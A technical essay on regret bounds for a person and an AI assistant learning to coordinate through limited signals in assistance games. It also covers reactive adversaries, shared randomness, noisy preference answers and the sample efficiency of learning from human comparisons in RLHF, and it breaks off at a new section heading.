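The proof by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues turns a good learner into a method for the maximum coverage problem. Suppose an efficient pair had vanishing regret against 70% of the benchmark. Someone could use it to tell collections in which some k sets contain every element from collections in which no k sets contain more than 66.6% of them, which Feige showed to be NP-hard:

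1. Turn the collection of sets into an assistance game with k signals, as in the coverage reduction.
2. Draw a long sequence of preferences at random and let the pair play until its average regret is below 0.017.
3. Calculate the average reward of every joint policy that the pair used along the way.
4. Answer yes if any of them earns more than 67.5%, and no otherwise.

If no k sets contain more than 66.6% of the elements, no joint policy can earn 67.5%, so the answer is no. If some k sets contain every element, the benchmark earns 1 a round and the pair's expected average is at least 68.3%. In at least about 2.6% of runs, then, at least one of the pair's policies must earn more than 67.5%. Repeating the run 300 times would reduce the chance of missing a yes to less than one in a thousand.

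The theorem covers learners whose regret is at most a polynomial in the size of the game, multiplied by T raised to a power less than 1. It doesn't exclude a regret such as T/log T, which is also sublinear.

The benchmark has the same M signals, so a shortage of signals doesn't cause this loss. A planner with unlimited computing power can match the full benchmark. If it chooses among all K assistant policies by multiplicative weights, its exact regret is at most √(T log K / 2). With 65,536 policies and a million rounds, that is about 2,400, or 0.24% of the maximum reward. This limit grows slowly with the size of the game, but the computing time grows very quickly. With 10 signals and 30 responses, the limit is only about 4,100, yet the planner would have to update about 6 × 10^14 weights after every round.

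The two separate players can also match the full benchmark, because the decomposition works just as well with α = 1. The person can limit the number of policy changes by lowering each policy's weight according to the reward it would have missed, and keeping the current policy with a probability equal to its new weight divided by its old one. (Agarwal and colleagues credit the idea behind this step to Geulen and colleagues in 2010.) If the person adjusts the weights slowly enough to make about 630 changes in a million rounds, and announces each in 28 signals, the pair's exact regret is at most about 35,000, or 3.5% of the maximum reward. A computer can easily handle the game's 65,536 policies, so exhaustive search gives a useful guarantee over a million rounds, while the efficient method's bound exceeds the maximum reward.

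Efficient methods can also do much better than 63% on ordinary problems. Si Salem and colleagues tested theirs on several tasks, including spreading influence through social networks and forming teams. They measured its average reward as a percentage of the reward from the best fixed fractions, which is at least as high as any fixed policy's. On the team task, which had the same kind of constraint as an assistance game, the better of their two versions reached 99.4% after 99 rounds, while random choice reached 60%. On a network from the review site Epinions, it reached 92.5% after 149 rounds, while random choice reached 63%. An older greedy method did better than theirs on film-rating data. None of these tasks was an assistance game, and one decision-maker controlled everything, so the results apply to the planner's part of the problem but not to the difficulty of coordinating.

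### What the guarantees assume

The T^(3/4) result requires little of the assistant, which needs only its list of possible responses and the rewards it receives. It can use any algorithm whose tracking regret is of the best possible order. The person's task is harder. With 4 signals and 16 responses, they have to maintain 64 fractions, sample from a complicated distribution and ignore the assistant's mistakes. Nobody would do this in their head, and software could do it for them only if they told it their exact preference every round. That makes sense if the limit is on what the software can send to the assistant, but not if it is on what the person can express, because they then couldn't tell the software their exact preference either.

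The assistant still learns if the person keeps to a fixed habit. The tracking bound compares the assistant with the best responses to whatever the person does, so over time the assistant responds to the habit about as well as possible. But it can't correct the habit, so a person who always presses left for tea or coffee and right for water will keep the pair stuck at 70%.

Help based on the best plan can also backfire if the person doesn't follow their part of it. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users*, study an assistant that can only make suggestions. They show that suggesting the best action for the task can leave users worse off than no help. Their alternative method estimates how likely the user is to accept a suggestion and what the user will do after rejecting it.

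The person must also know what reward every combination of signal and response would have earned. In the 2019 model by Chan and colleagues, people are still learning what they like, and they see the reward only for the option the robot took, so they couldn't run the planner's calculation as it stands.

To learn its policy by trial and error, the assistant needs to see a reward after every round, but a person who presses a button for tea may not rate every drink that arrives. With the shared-string method, the assistant never has to see a reward, because the person's calculation uses only preferences and the assistant follows whatever policy it decodes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues don't mention this advantage. In *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026) also do without observed rewards. They prove that repeated interaction leads to optimal policies even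 though the helper sees neither the cost that the pair is trying to minimise nor its values.

The shared-string method requires the players to agree on a code before play. They can't skip the learning by agreeing on the best joint policy instead, because that policy depends on how often each preference will come up, which neither of them knows yet. The code lets the person describe any policy later, after seeing more of the sequence.

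Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether a pair can reach the √T rate without such an agreement. *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness* (2026) gives some reason to think a pair can. It reaches this rate in a related game where several players choose among the same slot machines and can't tell when their choices collide. All the players know a table of possible plans. After the rewards are fixed, one player privately picks a row, and the others gradually work out from their own rewards which row it is. The first player can't see who has worked it out, so that player waits until enough reward has passed for everyone to know the row.

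The assistance game looks easier in this respect, because the assistant sees every signal. The person could draw the random string privately and send it in the first 20 rounds, which would reduce the total reward by at most 20. The code is harder to replace, because both players need the same names for the signals and responses. They could establish these names by each taking all their actions in a fixed order at the start, if both knew to do so and could see each other's actions. That would still require an agreement about how to begin, so the answer to the open question may depend on how much shared procedure counts as prior agreement.

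The best possible dependence on the numbers of signals and responses is also unknown. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues suspect that their bounds are too high here. The enormous numbers of rounds in the examples above come largely from the factors that involve these two numbers and from the logarithms. The researchers also propose extending the model to long tasks in which the preference stays the same, and to assistants that have private information.

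## Why no pair can keep up with an adversary that reacts

If a pair doesn't randomize, a reactive adversary can hold its score to zero. With two buttons, the assistant can bring at most two of the three drinks in any round. An adversary that knows both players' algorithms and has watched every earlier round can work out which drink the pair will get wrong and make the person want that one. It can do this in every round. Yet the person must want at least one of the drinks in no more than a third of the rounds, so in hindsight a fixed joint policy that left out that drink would have scored at least two thirds.

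Randomising protects a single learner against an adversary that reacts. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses a randomised learner because a deterministic one can't achieve sublinear regret against such an adversary. Altschuler and Talwar (2018), in *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching*, point out that a learner who can switch freely between options can do well whether or not the adversary reacts. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that randomising doesn't protect a pair in the same way, because each player has to draw their own random numbers and the adversary knows everything the two players have in common.

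### Some preference fails at least half the time

The proof uses an identification game with one fewer signal than preferences (M = N − 1). Before each round, the adversary can calculate how likely each player is to choose each policy, but it doesn't know which policies they will draw.

The players' choices may be linked through past events. If coffee went wrong in round 10, both players may change their policies in round 11. But the adversary saw round 10 too, and once it takes the history into account, only each player's private random numbers remain uncertain. Those numbers are independent of each other, so the two policies are independent given the history.

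This means that the chance of getting θ right is the same sum as in a single round: the person's probability h(a|θ) of sending signal a times the assistant's probability g(θ|a) of then naming θ, added up over all signals. The rest of the argument is counting:

1. This sum is a weighted average of the values g(θ|a). If it is above 1/2, then g(θ|a) must be above 1/2 for at least one signal, which means the assistant usually reads that signal as θ.
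2. The assistant can't usually read the same signal as two different preferences, because its probabilities after each signal add up to 1.
3. There are only N − 1 signals, so at most N − 1 preferences can have a signal that the assistant usually reads correctly. At least one preference has none, and the assistant gets it right at most half the time.
4. The adversary finds that preference and gives it to the person.

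The pair's expected total is therefore at most T/2. The benchmark leaves out only the rarest preference and earns at least (N − 1)T/N, so

expected regret ≥ (N − 1)T/N − T/2 = (N − 2)T/(2N)

For three drinks and two buttons, the regret is at least T/6. In 6,000 rounds, the pair earns at most 3,000 on average, while the benchmark earns at least 4,000.

Suppose the person presses left for tea and right for coffee or water, and the assistant answers a right press with coffee half the time and water otherwise. The adversary makes the person want coffee or water. After many such requests, it seems sensible to give coffee and water separate buttons and have tea share one of them. Once the pair does this, the adversary switches to tea. The pair keeps fitting its buttons to the preferences of earlier rounds, while the adversary chooses whichever preference the current buttons serve worst.

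### When the shortage is larger

If there are several signals too few, the adversary can simply ignore some of the preferences. Before the game, it picks M + 1 of them and never uses the rest, so the same proof applies with M + 1 in place of N. For any M greater than 1 and less than N, the regret is at least

(M − 1)T/(2M + 2)

It doesn't help the players to know which preferences the adversary has picked. The figures per round are:

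| Signals | Preferences in use | Pair earns at most | Benchmark earns at least | Regret is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 9 | 10 | 1/2 | 9/10 | 2/5 |

The regret grows with the number of signals because the benchmark, the best fixed joint policy, fails less often, while the pair's minimum failure rate stays the same. With 999 signals for 1,000 preferences, the benchmark fails in at most one round in a thousand, but two players who randomise separately still fail in at least half of the rounds.

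These figures are for exact regret, whereas the guarantees for fixed-in-advance sequences are for approximate regret. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues don't work out the approximate version of this theorem, but it follows from the table. With nine signals, 63% of the benchmark is about 0.57 a round, so the pair falls short of even this reduced target by at least 0.07. The reduced target first exceeds 1/2 with four signals, at about 0.506, so with four or more signals no pair can guarantee sublinear approximate regret against a reactive adversary. With two or three signals, the target is below 1/2 and this argument is inconclusive.

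A pair would lose to this adversary even with enough computing power to search through every policy instantly. The 63% barrier, in contrast, came from the difficulty of that search.

### The cost of drawing separately

If the players shared random numbers that the adversary couldn't see, they could do better. The difference is easy to calculate by comparing the success rates that the players can guarantee in an identification game, whichever preference the adversary picks. (Ananthakrishnan and colleagues don't give these rates, but the proofs need only the counting above.)

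Players who randomise independently can guarantee a success probability of 1/k, where k is ⌈N/M⌉, or N/M rounded up to a whole number. They divide the preferences into M groups of nearly equal size and use one signal for each group, and the assistant guesses at random within the group. They can't guarantee more, because every preference would then need a signal that the assistant reads as that preference with probability above 1/k. One signal can do this for at most k − 1 preferences, so M signals can cover at most M × (k − 1), which is always less than N.

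Players with hidden shared randomness can guarantee M/N but no more. They reach M/N by randomly choosing which preferences get a signal, just as the die roll determined which drink had no button.

For three drinks and two buttons, the rates are 1/2 for independent players and 2/3 for players with shared randomness. The difference, 1/6, is the regret per round in the theorem. With four drinks and two buttons, both rates are 1/2, so players lose nothing by drawing separately. An adversary that spread its requests evenly over all four drinks would hold the pair to 1/2, but the benchmark would also get only 1/2. The adversary gains by leaving out one preference and using only three of the drinks, because the pair's limit stays at 1/2 while the benchmark rises to at least 2/3.

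Game theorists call this kind of loss the "price of uncorrelation". *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) defines it, for teams that share a goal and face an adversary, as the value a team can guarantee with joint randomisation divided by the value it can guarantee without it. For the three drinks, this ratio is (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3, and in an identification game it is always less than 2.

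In other games, randomizing separately can hurt a team much more. Suppose two teammates and an adversary each pick a number from 1 to 10, and the team wins only if all three numbers match. Teammates who share a random number win a tenth of the time. If they draw separately, they can guarantee only one win in a hundred, which is worse by a factor of 10. Basilico and colleagues prove that for two teammates this factor can never exceed the number of actions each player has. Schulman and Vazirani measure the loss as a difference rather than a ratio, according to *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (2023).

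Fresh shared randomness in every round would make the regret sublinear again. In the drinks example, the players could agree on three joint policies, each leaving out a different drink. They would start by weighting the policies equally and use the shared random numbers to draw the same policy each round. After the round, both know that the person wanted either the drink they served, if it was right, or the drink the policy left out, if it was wrong. Both can therefore update the weights in the same way, as a single planner would. The standard guarantee for multiplicative weights limits the regret to √(T log 3 / 2), or about 57 in 6,000 rounds, compared with at least 1,000 for players who draw separately.

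In a larger game, the assistant can't always work out the preference afterwards, but both players know which joint policy they drew and what reward it earned. They can therefore run a bandit algorithm with each joint policy as an arm. The regret is still sublinear, though it can be very large when there are many joint policies.

The numbers have to stay secret until the adversary has chosen the preference. A long list that the players agree on before the game would work, if they use each entry only once. They can't create the list during play, because if the person rolls a die in private and sends the result through the buttons, the adversary sees it too. A shared code for describing policies has the same weakness, because the adversary sees every announcement.

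### The same dilemma with slot machines

*Non-Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result in a game without hidden preferences. Alice and Bob each choose one of three slot machines. The adversary sets a loss between 0 and 1 for each machine, but if both players choose the same machine, both lose 1. The players can't communicate and have no shared randomness.

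Before each round, the adversary checks how likely each player is to choose each machine. If either player will choose some machine with probability at least 3/4, the adversary sets that machine's loss to 1 and the others to 0, so the pair expects to lose at least 3/4. Otherwise, there must be a machine that each player chooses with probability at least 1/8, so they collide on it with probability at least 1/64. In that case the adversary sets every loss to 0, and the pair still expects to lose at least 2/64 = 1/32 from collisions.

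The best fixed pair of machines never collides, and it loses at most 2/3 on average in the rounds where the adversary punishes predictability. The players therefore do worse than this pair by at least 1/12 in those rounds and 1/32 in the others, so their regret is at least T/32. This holds even if the players are told whenever they collide. The √T rate in *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness* thus depends on the losses being fixed in advance.

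In both games, a player has to be predictable to their partner and unpredictable to the adversary. They can't be both if the adversary knows everything the partner knows.

### Learners who pay to change their minds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare their theorem to an older one about a single learner that is penalized for changing actions. Altschuler and Talwar give a version in which the learner has two actions and can switch between them at most S times. In each round, the adversary assigns a loss of 1 to the action the learner used in the previous round and a loss of 0 to the other.

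The learner loses 1 in every round after the first unless it switches, so its total loss is at least T − 1 − S. The two actions' losses add up to 1 in each of those rounds, so the better action loses at most (T − 1)/2. The regret is therefore at least (T − 1)/2 − S, or about 2,900 with 6,000 rounds and 100 switches. A learner that can switch without limit but loses at least 1 for each switch does no better, because it loses at least 1 in each of those rounds whether it switches or stays.

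The comparison is imperfect, since Altschuler and Talwar's learner loses only because it can't switch often enough. The two players in an assistance game lose even though they can change their policies every round without penalty.

The algorithms for sequences fixed in advance have both weaknesses, because the person changes policy as rarely as possible. With the shared code, the assistant follows one policy between announcements. A reactive adversary could ask for a drink that this policy leaves out, and the pair would earn nothing until the next change.

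### One signal, or enough signals

For M = 1, the formula (M − 1)T/(2M + 2) gives zero. A person with only one button can't tell the assistant anything, so only the assistant's choice matters. The game becomes an ordinary prediction problem in which the assistant guesses what the person will want next.

The adversary can still limit the success rate to 1/N by picking the preference that the assistant is least likely to name. But if it does, no fixed guess will have done much better in hindsight. Arora and colleagues quote a regret bound of √(7TN log N) for Exp3, a standard randomised bandit algorithm. With N = 3 drinks and T = 6,000 rounds, the bound is about 370.

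Adding a second button therefore raises the regret that the adversary can force, from order √T to at least T/6. The person is no worse off, because the success rate that the pair can guarantee rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Regret grows because the benchmark gains more from the second button than the pair does.

The problem disappears again once there are at least as many signals as preferences. The person gives each preference its own button and never changes the code. When the assistant brings the wrong drink after some button, it rules out that drink for that button and doesn't repeat the mistake. Each of the N buttons can cause at most N − 1 mistakes, so there are at most N(N − 1) in the whole game, or 6 for three drinks. The adversary can decide when these mistakes happen but can't raise this limit.

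The assistant can halve this number by trying the drinks in the same order for every button. If the order is tea, coffee, water, the tea button leads to no mistakes, the coffee button to one, and the water button to two, for a total of three. In general, the total is at most N(N − 1)/2.

Having one signal too few therefore makes the regret grow with the length of the game. With 30 preferences and 30 signals, the regret never exceeds 435, however long the game lasts. With 29 signals, it is at least 28/60 of the number of rounds, or about 467,000 after a million rounds.

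In games with more general rewards, avoiding linear regret doesn't always require as many signals as preferences. The theorem shows only that some games with fewer signals than preferences force linear regret. In the library with 1,000 books and four trolleys, four buttons are enough for full reward. The person uses one button per trolley, and the assistant brings the same trolley each time a button is pressed until that trolley turns out to be wrong, then tries another. The assistant can make at most three mistakes per button, so the regret is at most 12 even though the adversary can choose from 1,000 preferences. A reactive adversary can keep increasing the regret only if no joint policy satisfies every preference.

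### What the lost reward means

The regret in the theorem is reward that the players could not have earned by following a fixed policy, because the adversary would have reacted to that policy too. Suppose the adversary in the drinks game always picks the preference least likely to succeed. The pair then ends up at least 1,000 behind a fixed policy that serves, say, tea and coffee. But if the players had used that policy from the start, the person would have wanted water every time, and they would have earned nothing. They earn about 3,000 by guessing at random within groups.

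Arora and colleagues propose a different measure, policy regret, which compares a learner's total with what a fixed policy would have earned if the learner had followed it, including any changes in how the adversary reacted. The pair in the example has a policy regret of about −3,000. Against Altschuler and Talwar's adversary, a learner that never switched would lose in every round after the first, so also by this measure, no fixed action would have done better than the learner did.

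Arora and colleagues show that for any learner, some reactive adversary can force linear policy regret. The adversary looks only at the learner's first action. If it is a particular action that the learner had some chance of choosing, the learner suffers the maximum loss in every later round. Otherwise, the learner never loses anything. The learner can't recover from an unlucky first choice, and it had no way of knowing which action to avoid. Ordinary regret is zero in this example because all actions do equally well after the first round.

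### Do preferences react like this?

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) uses the weather as an example of an environment that is unaffected by what the learner does, and competitors in the stock market as an example of one that reacts. A person with an assistant is not much like either. What the person wants may well depend on what the assistant has done, but the two share the same reward, so the person has no reason to become as hard to please as possible.

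The adversary in the theorem also needs to know both players' algorithms and the full history, which it uses to find the preference that the pair is about to serve worst. A hostile third party might do this if it could control what the person needed. A person's tastes could drift in the same direction by accident, for example if they came to want whatever they had been getting least. But their tastes would then be reacting to what the assistant did in the past, not to what it is likely to do next, and the players could anticipate the drift.

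Regret grows linearly even if the adversary acts only occasionally, but the rate depends on how often it acts. Suppose one of the three drinks is chosen uniformly at random in 90% of the rounds, and the adversary chooses in the other 10%. The pair succeeds in at most 2/3 of the random rounds and 1/2 of the adversary's, while the benchmark succeeds in at least 2/3 of all rounds. By this calculation, regret is at least 1/60 a round, or 100 over 6,000 rounds, compared with 1,000 when the adversary chooses every time.

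A short memory also weakens an adversary. If it reacts only to the last few actions, a single learner can repeat each action for a block of rounds longer than the adversary's memory. After the first few rounds of a block, the adversary is reacting only to the current action, so the learner sees how well that action does when used consistently. Arora and colleagues use this method to reduce policy regret to order T^(2/3). *Bandits with Feedback Graphs and Switching Costs* (2019) gives this as the best possible rate, ignoring logarithms. A switching cost is an example of a one-round memory because it depends only on the current action and the one before it, as *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (2018) explains.

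Other research instead limits how precisely the adversary can choose. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020) gives regret bounds for a learner facing an adversary that can react to the past but whose choices always contain some randomness.

These positive results are all for a single learner, so they would apply to a planner who controls both policies but not directly to two separate players. The method of holding actions in blocks might carry over if the players shared a code. The person could choose a joint policy for each block and announce it at the start, which would take a few more rounds per block. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues don't analyse reactions of this limited kind, and their theorem doesn't rule out performing well against them.

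Some reactions make the assistant's job easier. Suppose the person never wants the same drink twice in a row. Once the assistant knows the last request was for tea, it knows the next will be for coffee or water, and two buttons are enough to tell them apart. If the pair have agreed what the buttons mean after each drink, they can succeed in every round from then on.

Or suppose the person keeps wanting the same drink until it arrives, then wants one of the three at random. This preference reacts to the assistant, because after a failure the person still wants the same drink. The person presses left for tea and right for coffee or water. After a right press, the assistant tries coffee first, then water if coffee was wrong. Tea and coffee take one round each and water takes two, so the pair succeeds in three rounds out of four. The best fixed policy in hindsight also scores three quarters,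 since it can serve water, which is wanted in half of the rounds, and one other drink. The regret is therefore about zero with only two buttons, and the person always gets the right drink eventually.

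## Identifying a lasting preference through repeated signals

By pressing one of two buttons once, a person can't tell an assistant which of three drinks they want. If they keep wanting the same drink, two presses are enough, because they make four possible sequences. Left-left can mean tea, left-right coffee and right-left water, with right-right unused.

With M possible signals per round, k rounds can produce M^k different sequences. Identifying one of N lasting preferences exactly therefore takes the smallest k for which M^k is at least N, which is log_M N rounded up. Ten yes-or-no answers can separate 1,000 preferences, because 2^10 is 1,024. With eight possible signals per round, an assistant can correctly identify at most eight of the 1,000 preferences after one round, but all of them after four.

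The assistant cannot accumulate information about a preference that changes every round. If the person draws a new one of 1,000 preferences each round, the assistant has only one button press from which to identify each preference. With two buttons, its success rate is therefore at most 0.2% in round 10, the same limit as in round 1.

Many preferences last for a while and then change. If one of 1,000 preferences lasts for 100 rounds, the person can use the signals in the first ten to identify it, and the assistant gets at least 91 rounds right. If it lasts for only ten rounds, the assistant may get only the last one right. The person also has to let the assistant know when a new preference begins, for example with a prearranged string of signals.

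If the assistant sees its rewards, it could find a lasting preference without any signals by trying the 1,000 possibilities one after another. It would fail about 500 times on average and 999 times at most. With ten presses, it would fail at most nine times.

The assistant must also remember the earlier signals. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) models a receiver whose memory is too small to follow everything the sender follows. In one example, the sender can distinguish 781 classes of past events and the receiver only 289. If all classes are equally common, the sender needs at least log₂(781/289), or about 1.4 bits per step, to make up the difference. At lower rates, the receiver keeps misreading some of what the sender intends. This minimum applies at every step because messages can change how the receiver acts but can't enlarge its memory.

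### When some answers are wrong

Suppose each yes-or-no answer is right 70% of the time, and the errors are independent. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, the answer starts with one bit of uncertainty. The person's errors account for 0.881 bits of it, so the answer carries

1 + 0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.119 bits

The channel capacity of such an answer is about 0.119 bits, so k answers provide at most about 0.119 × k bits, even if the assistant chooses each question in light of the earlier answers. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely preferences takes log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits, so the assistant needs at least about 84 answers to do so with almost no errors.

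| Answers that are right | Bits per answer, at most | Answers needed for 1,000 preferences, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 19 |
| 80% | 0.278 | 36 |
| 70% | 0.119 | 84 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 344 |

These numbers are minimums, and even that many answers may not be enough. If errors are independent, some chance of a mistake always remains, so the assistant can't be certain of recovering the preference exactly. If it is allowed to be wrong 10% of the time, Fano's inequality lowers the minimum from 84 answers to about 67.

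A simple method needs many more answers. The assistant could choose ten questions that each halve the list of preferences, ask each one 31 times and accept the majority answer to each. It would then identify the right preference about 91% of the time, after 310 answers.

A more efficient assistant keeps a probability for every preference and updates it after each answer. It asks whether the preference is in a group whose probabilities add up to one half. After a yes, it multiplies the probabilities inside the group by 0.7 and those outside by 0.3, then rescales them all to add up to 1. Later answers can restore the probability that a wrong answer took away. As long as the assistant can find a group with half the probability, every question provides the full 0.119 bits on average.

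Badly chosen questions waste most of this capacity. If the assistant starts by asking about a single preference out of 1,000, the probability of a yes is about 30% whether or not it knows anything about the person. The answer provides only about 0.0005 bits, less than 1/200 of what a halving question provides. Even with perfect answers, asking about one preference at a time takes about 500 questions on average.

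When some preferences are more common than others, the best questions to ask depend on how common each one is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the person wants tea, and 999 other drinks are equally likely to be what they want instead. The assistant should then ask about tea first. With perfect answers, it needs about six questions on average instead of ten, although it sometimes needs 11.

Repetition helps only if the errors are independent. A person who thinks "strong" means "hot" will give the same wrong answer every time, so the majority of 31 answers will also be wrong. The assistant would have to ask a different question to discover the misunderstanding.

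### Comparisons in the training of language models

Developers of language models rely heavily on two-signal messages. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The developers fit a reward function to many such choices, then train the model to produce responses with high rewards. Each choice carries at most one bit of information, however long the responses are.

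The usual model of these choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If the two responses have rewards r₁ and r₂, the annotator picks the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

A difference of 0.85 in reward gives a 70% chance of picking the better response. Equal rewards give a coin toss.

A numerical reward seems to tell a learner more than a comparison does, because anyone who knows the two rewards can work out which is higher. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, asked how much this difference costs. They placed a program between the annotators and an ordinary learning algorithm that expects numerical rewards. The program keeps a set of all the reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward for some behaviour, the program does the following:

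1. If the remaining reward functions nearly agree about the behaviour, it returns their value without asking anyone.
2. Otherwise, it asks annotators to compare the behaviour with a fixed reference, many times over.
3. It converts the share of wins into a difference in reward, returns that number, and discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

For example, if the behaviour wins 70 of 100 comparisons against the reference, the estimated difference is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, with a standard error of about 0.22. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 1,900 comparisons. If the behaviour wins 99 of 100, the estimate is 4.6, but the standard error is about 1, so a reference that almost always loses gives an imprecise estimate.

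Wang and colleagues prove that the learning algorithm needs no more trials in its environment than it would with numerical rewards. Ignoring logarithms, the number of comparisons is at most of order

d² / (α² × g²)

Here d measures how complex the possible reward functions are, g is the reward error the algorithm can tolerate, and α is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into choice probabilities. The annotators' work doesn't grow with the number of trials, because the program stops querying them once it can predict their answers.

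They conclude that learning from comparisons takes little or no extra work. This is right for the number of trials, but the number of comparisons annotators must make depends heavily on α. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 1/α² is about 26 if rewards differ by at most 1, and about 485 million if they can differ by 10. The theorem also assumes that the curve is known, because otherwise no number of comparisons would reveal some differences.

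Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) later improved the rates in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. They studied the objective that developers commonly use, which subtracts a penalty when the model's behaviour moves away from a reference model's. In each round, their algorithm draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference model, and a person picks between them. The algorithm then fits a preference model to all the choices so far and adopts the policy that looks best under that model.

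Such a greedy learner would normally risk settling too early on a mediocre response, but the penalty prevents this. Every policy that could be optimal gives each response at least e^(−η) times its probability under the reference model, where a larger η means a weaker penalty, so the learner keeps trying every response. Wu and colleagues prove that its regret grows only with log T, the same order that earlier researchers had proved for numerical rewards. Over a million rounds, log T is about 14, while √T is 1,000.

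However, their bound also contains the factor e^η. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, note that the best penalty weights for InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, were about 0.01 and 0.02. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, these weights correspond to η of 100 and 50, and even e^50 is about 5 × 10^21. With such a weak penalty, the bound guarantees nothing for any realistic number of comparisons.

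### Comparisons that teach the learner nothing

Li and Yan show that the choice of comparisons can determine whether an algorithm learns quickly or hardly at all. In their first example there are three responses, one with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. An existing algorithm measures uncertainty relative to the good response, and it favours the two bad ones because its estimates of how they compare with the good one are uncertain. But it draws both responses in each comparison from its current policy, so it mostly compares the two bad ones with each other, which doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

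The algorithm has at least a 16% chance of falling short of the best policy by at least 1/2 in every round for an exponentially long time. If the largest possible reward is 1 and the penalty weight is 0.05, that time is more than 240 million rounds.

Comparing each new response with one from the reference model can also fail. Suppose the reference model nearly always produces a terrible response, and two rare responses are much better, one slightly more so than the other. Both win almost every comparison with the terrible response, so the learner can't determine which is better.

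Li and Yan instead draw one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy. As the policies improve, more of the comparisons are between good responses that the learner can't yet rank. Under an assumption about how the reference model relates to human preferences, the regret then grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β is the penalty weight. With β = 0.02, this is barely faster than √T. Unlike the earlier guarantees, the bound has no exponential factor, but the proof covers only a fixed list of responses without prompts.

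### Sending a reward in a few bits

A person can also rate a single result instead of comparing two. *Solving Multi-Arm Bandit Using a Few Bits of Communication* (Hanna, Yang and Fragouli, 2021) studies how fine-grained such ratings need to be. In its model, a central learner chooses options for simple devices, such as small drones or wearable sensors, to try. Each device observes a numerical reward and sends it back in as few bits as possible.

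For rewards between 0 and 1, one bit per reward is enough. The device sends a 1 with probability equal to the reward, and a 0 otherwise. If the reward is 0.8, the average of many such reports is close to 0.8. A standard bandit algorithm that receives only these bits has a regret bound of the same order as one that receives the exact rewards.

The random step is essential. Suppose a person presses "good" whenever a drink deserves more than 0.5. Drinks worth 0.6 and 0.9 then get the same report every time, and the assistant never learns which is better. If the person randomises, the first drink gets "good" 60% of the time and the second 90%, and the assistant can tell them apart after a few dozen tries. Randomising couldn't raise the success rate of a single guess, but over many rounds it can preserve differences that a fixed rule would erase. (People are unlikely to randomise this precisely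 on purpose, though inconsistent ratings may have a similar effect.)

One-bit reports are much less efficient when rewards usually vary little but could fall anywhere in a wide range. If rewards can lie between −100 and 100 but typically vary by about 1, a one-bit report has to be either −100 or 100, and the regret bound grows about 100-fold. Hanna and colleagues avoid this by having the learner send the device a rough estimate of the reward. The device then reports the difference between the actual reward and the estimate, using short codes for small differences and longer codes for large ones.

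This method uses about 3.4 bits per reward on average and keeps the regret bound within 1.5 times the bound for exact rewards. In simulations with 100 options, about 3 bits per reward matched or nearly matched the performance of 32-bit numbers. The researchers prove that at least 2.2 bits are necessary if the device has no memory, regret is sublinear and the rounding error stays small relative to the variation in rewards. *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits with 1-bit Feedback* (2025) points out that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary for low regret, so a different kind of method might need fewer bits.

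A person could use the same idea by saying whether a drink was better or worse than usual, instead of rating it on its own. The result depends on each option having a fixed average reward, so it applies to lasting preferences but not to the changing ones in the online game.

### When the person is still finding out

The person may not know their own preference yet, as in the assistive bandit of Chan and colleagues, where the robot never sees the rewards and has to infer them from the options the person suggests.

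One simple strategy for the person is "win-stay, lose-shift". If the last drink was good, they suggest it again; if it was bad, they suggest another at random. Without a robot, this is a poor way to choose drinks, because a single bad cup of an excellent tea makes the person switch, and regret grows linearly. But it lets a robot infer exactly whether the last drink was good. If the robot brought coffee, the person suggests coffee again if that cup was good and something else if it was bad.

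Chan and colleagues prove that, when rewards are either 0 or 1, a robot paired with this person can match the best regret possible for someone who sees the rewards directly. The robot works out each reward from the person's next suggestion and runs the best bandit algorithm on the results. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, the pair's average regret was 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best strategy playing alone. The person could just as well press one button after a good drink and another after a bad one, so two signals are enough for any number of options.

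The search can still be long with two signals. If only one of 1,000 drinks is any good and the person hasn't tasted them, the pair has to try about 500 on average. A person who already knows which drink they want can identify it in ten presses. More buttons would reduce the number of presses, but they wouldn't help a person who doesn't yet know which drink they like.

Chan and colleagues also use Fano's inequality to calculate the minimum information the suggestions must convey. The minimum is about 8 bits if the robot is to pick the best of 1,000 options 90% of the time. In the simulations, strategies that conveyed more information in the first five rounds led to lower regret when the robot helped (correlation −0.82).

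The robot also needs a reasonable model of how the person learns. When the person followed win-stay, lose-shift, a robot trained to expect that strategy raised their total reward by 3.75 over the 50 rounds, while one that assumed the person already knew the best option and sometimes made mistakes lowered it by 1.97. A robot helped all four imperfect learners when it assumed that the person usually picks the option with the best record so far and occasionally experiments. The people were all simulated, so the experiments don't show which strategies real people use.

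Win-stay, lose-shift is also less useful when the person's suggestions take effect. In a version where the person and the robot take turns choosing, the pair spends a round on a worse option whenever the person makes a suggestion only to inform the robot.

### How many signals people give

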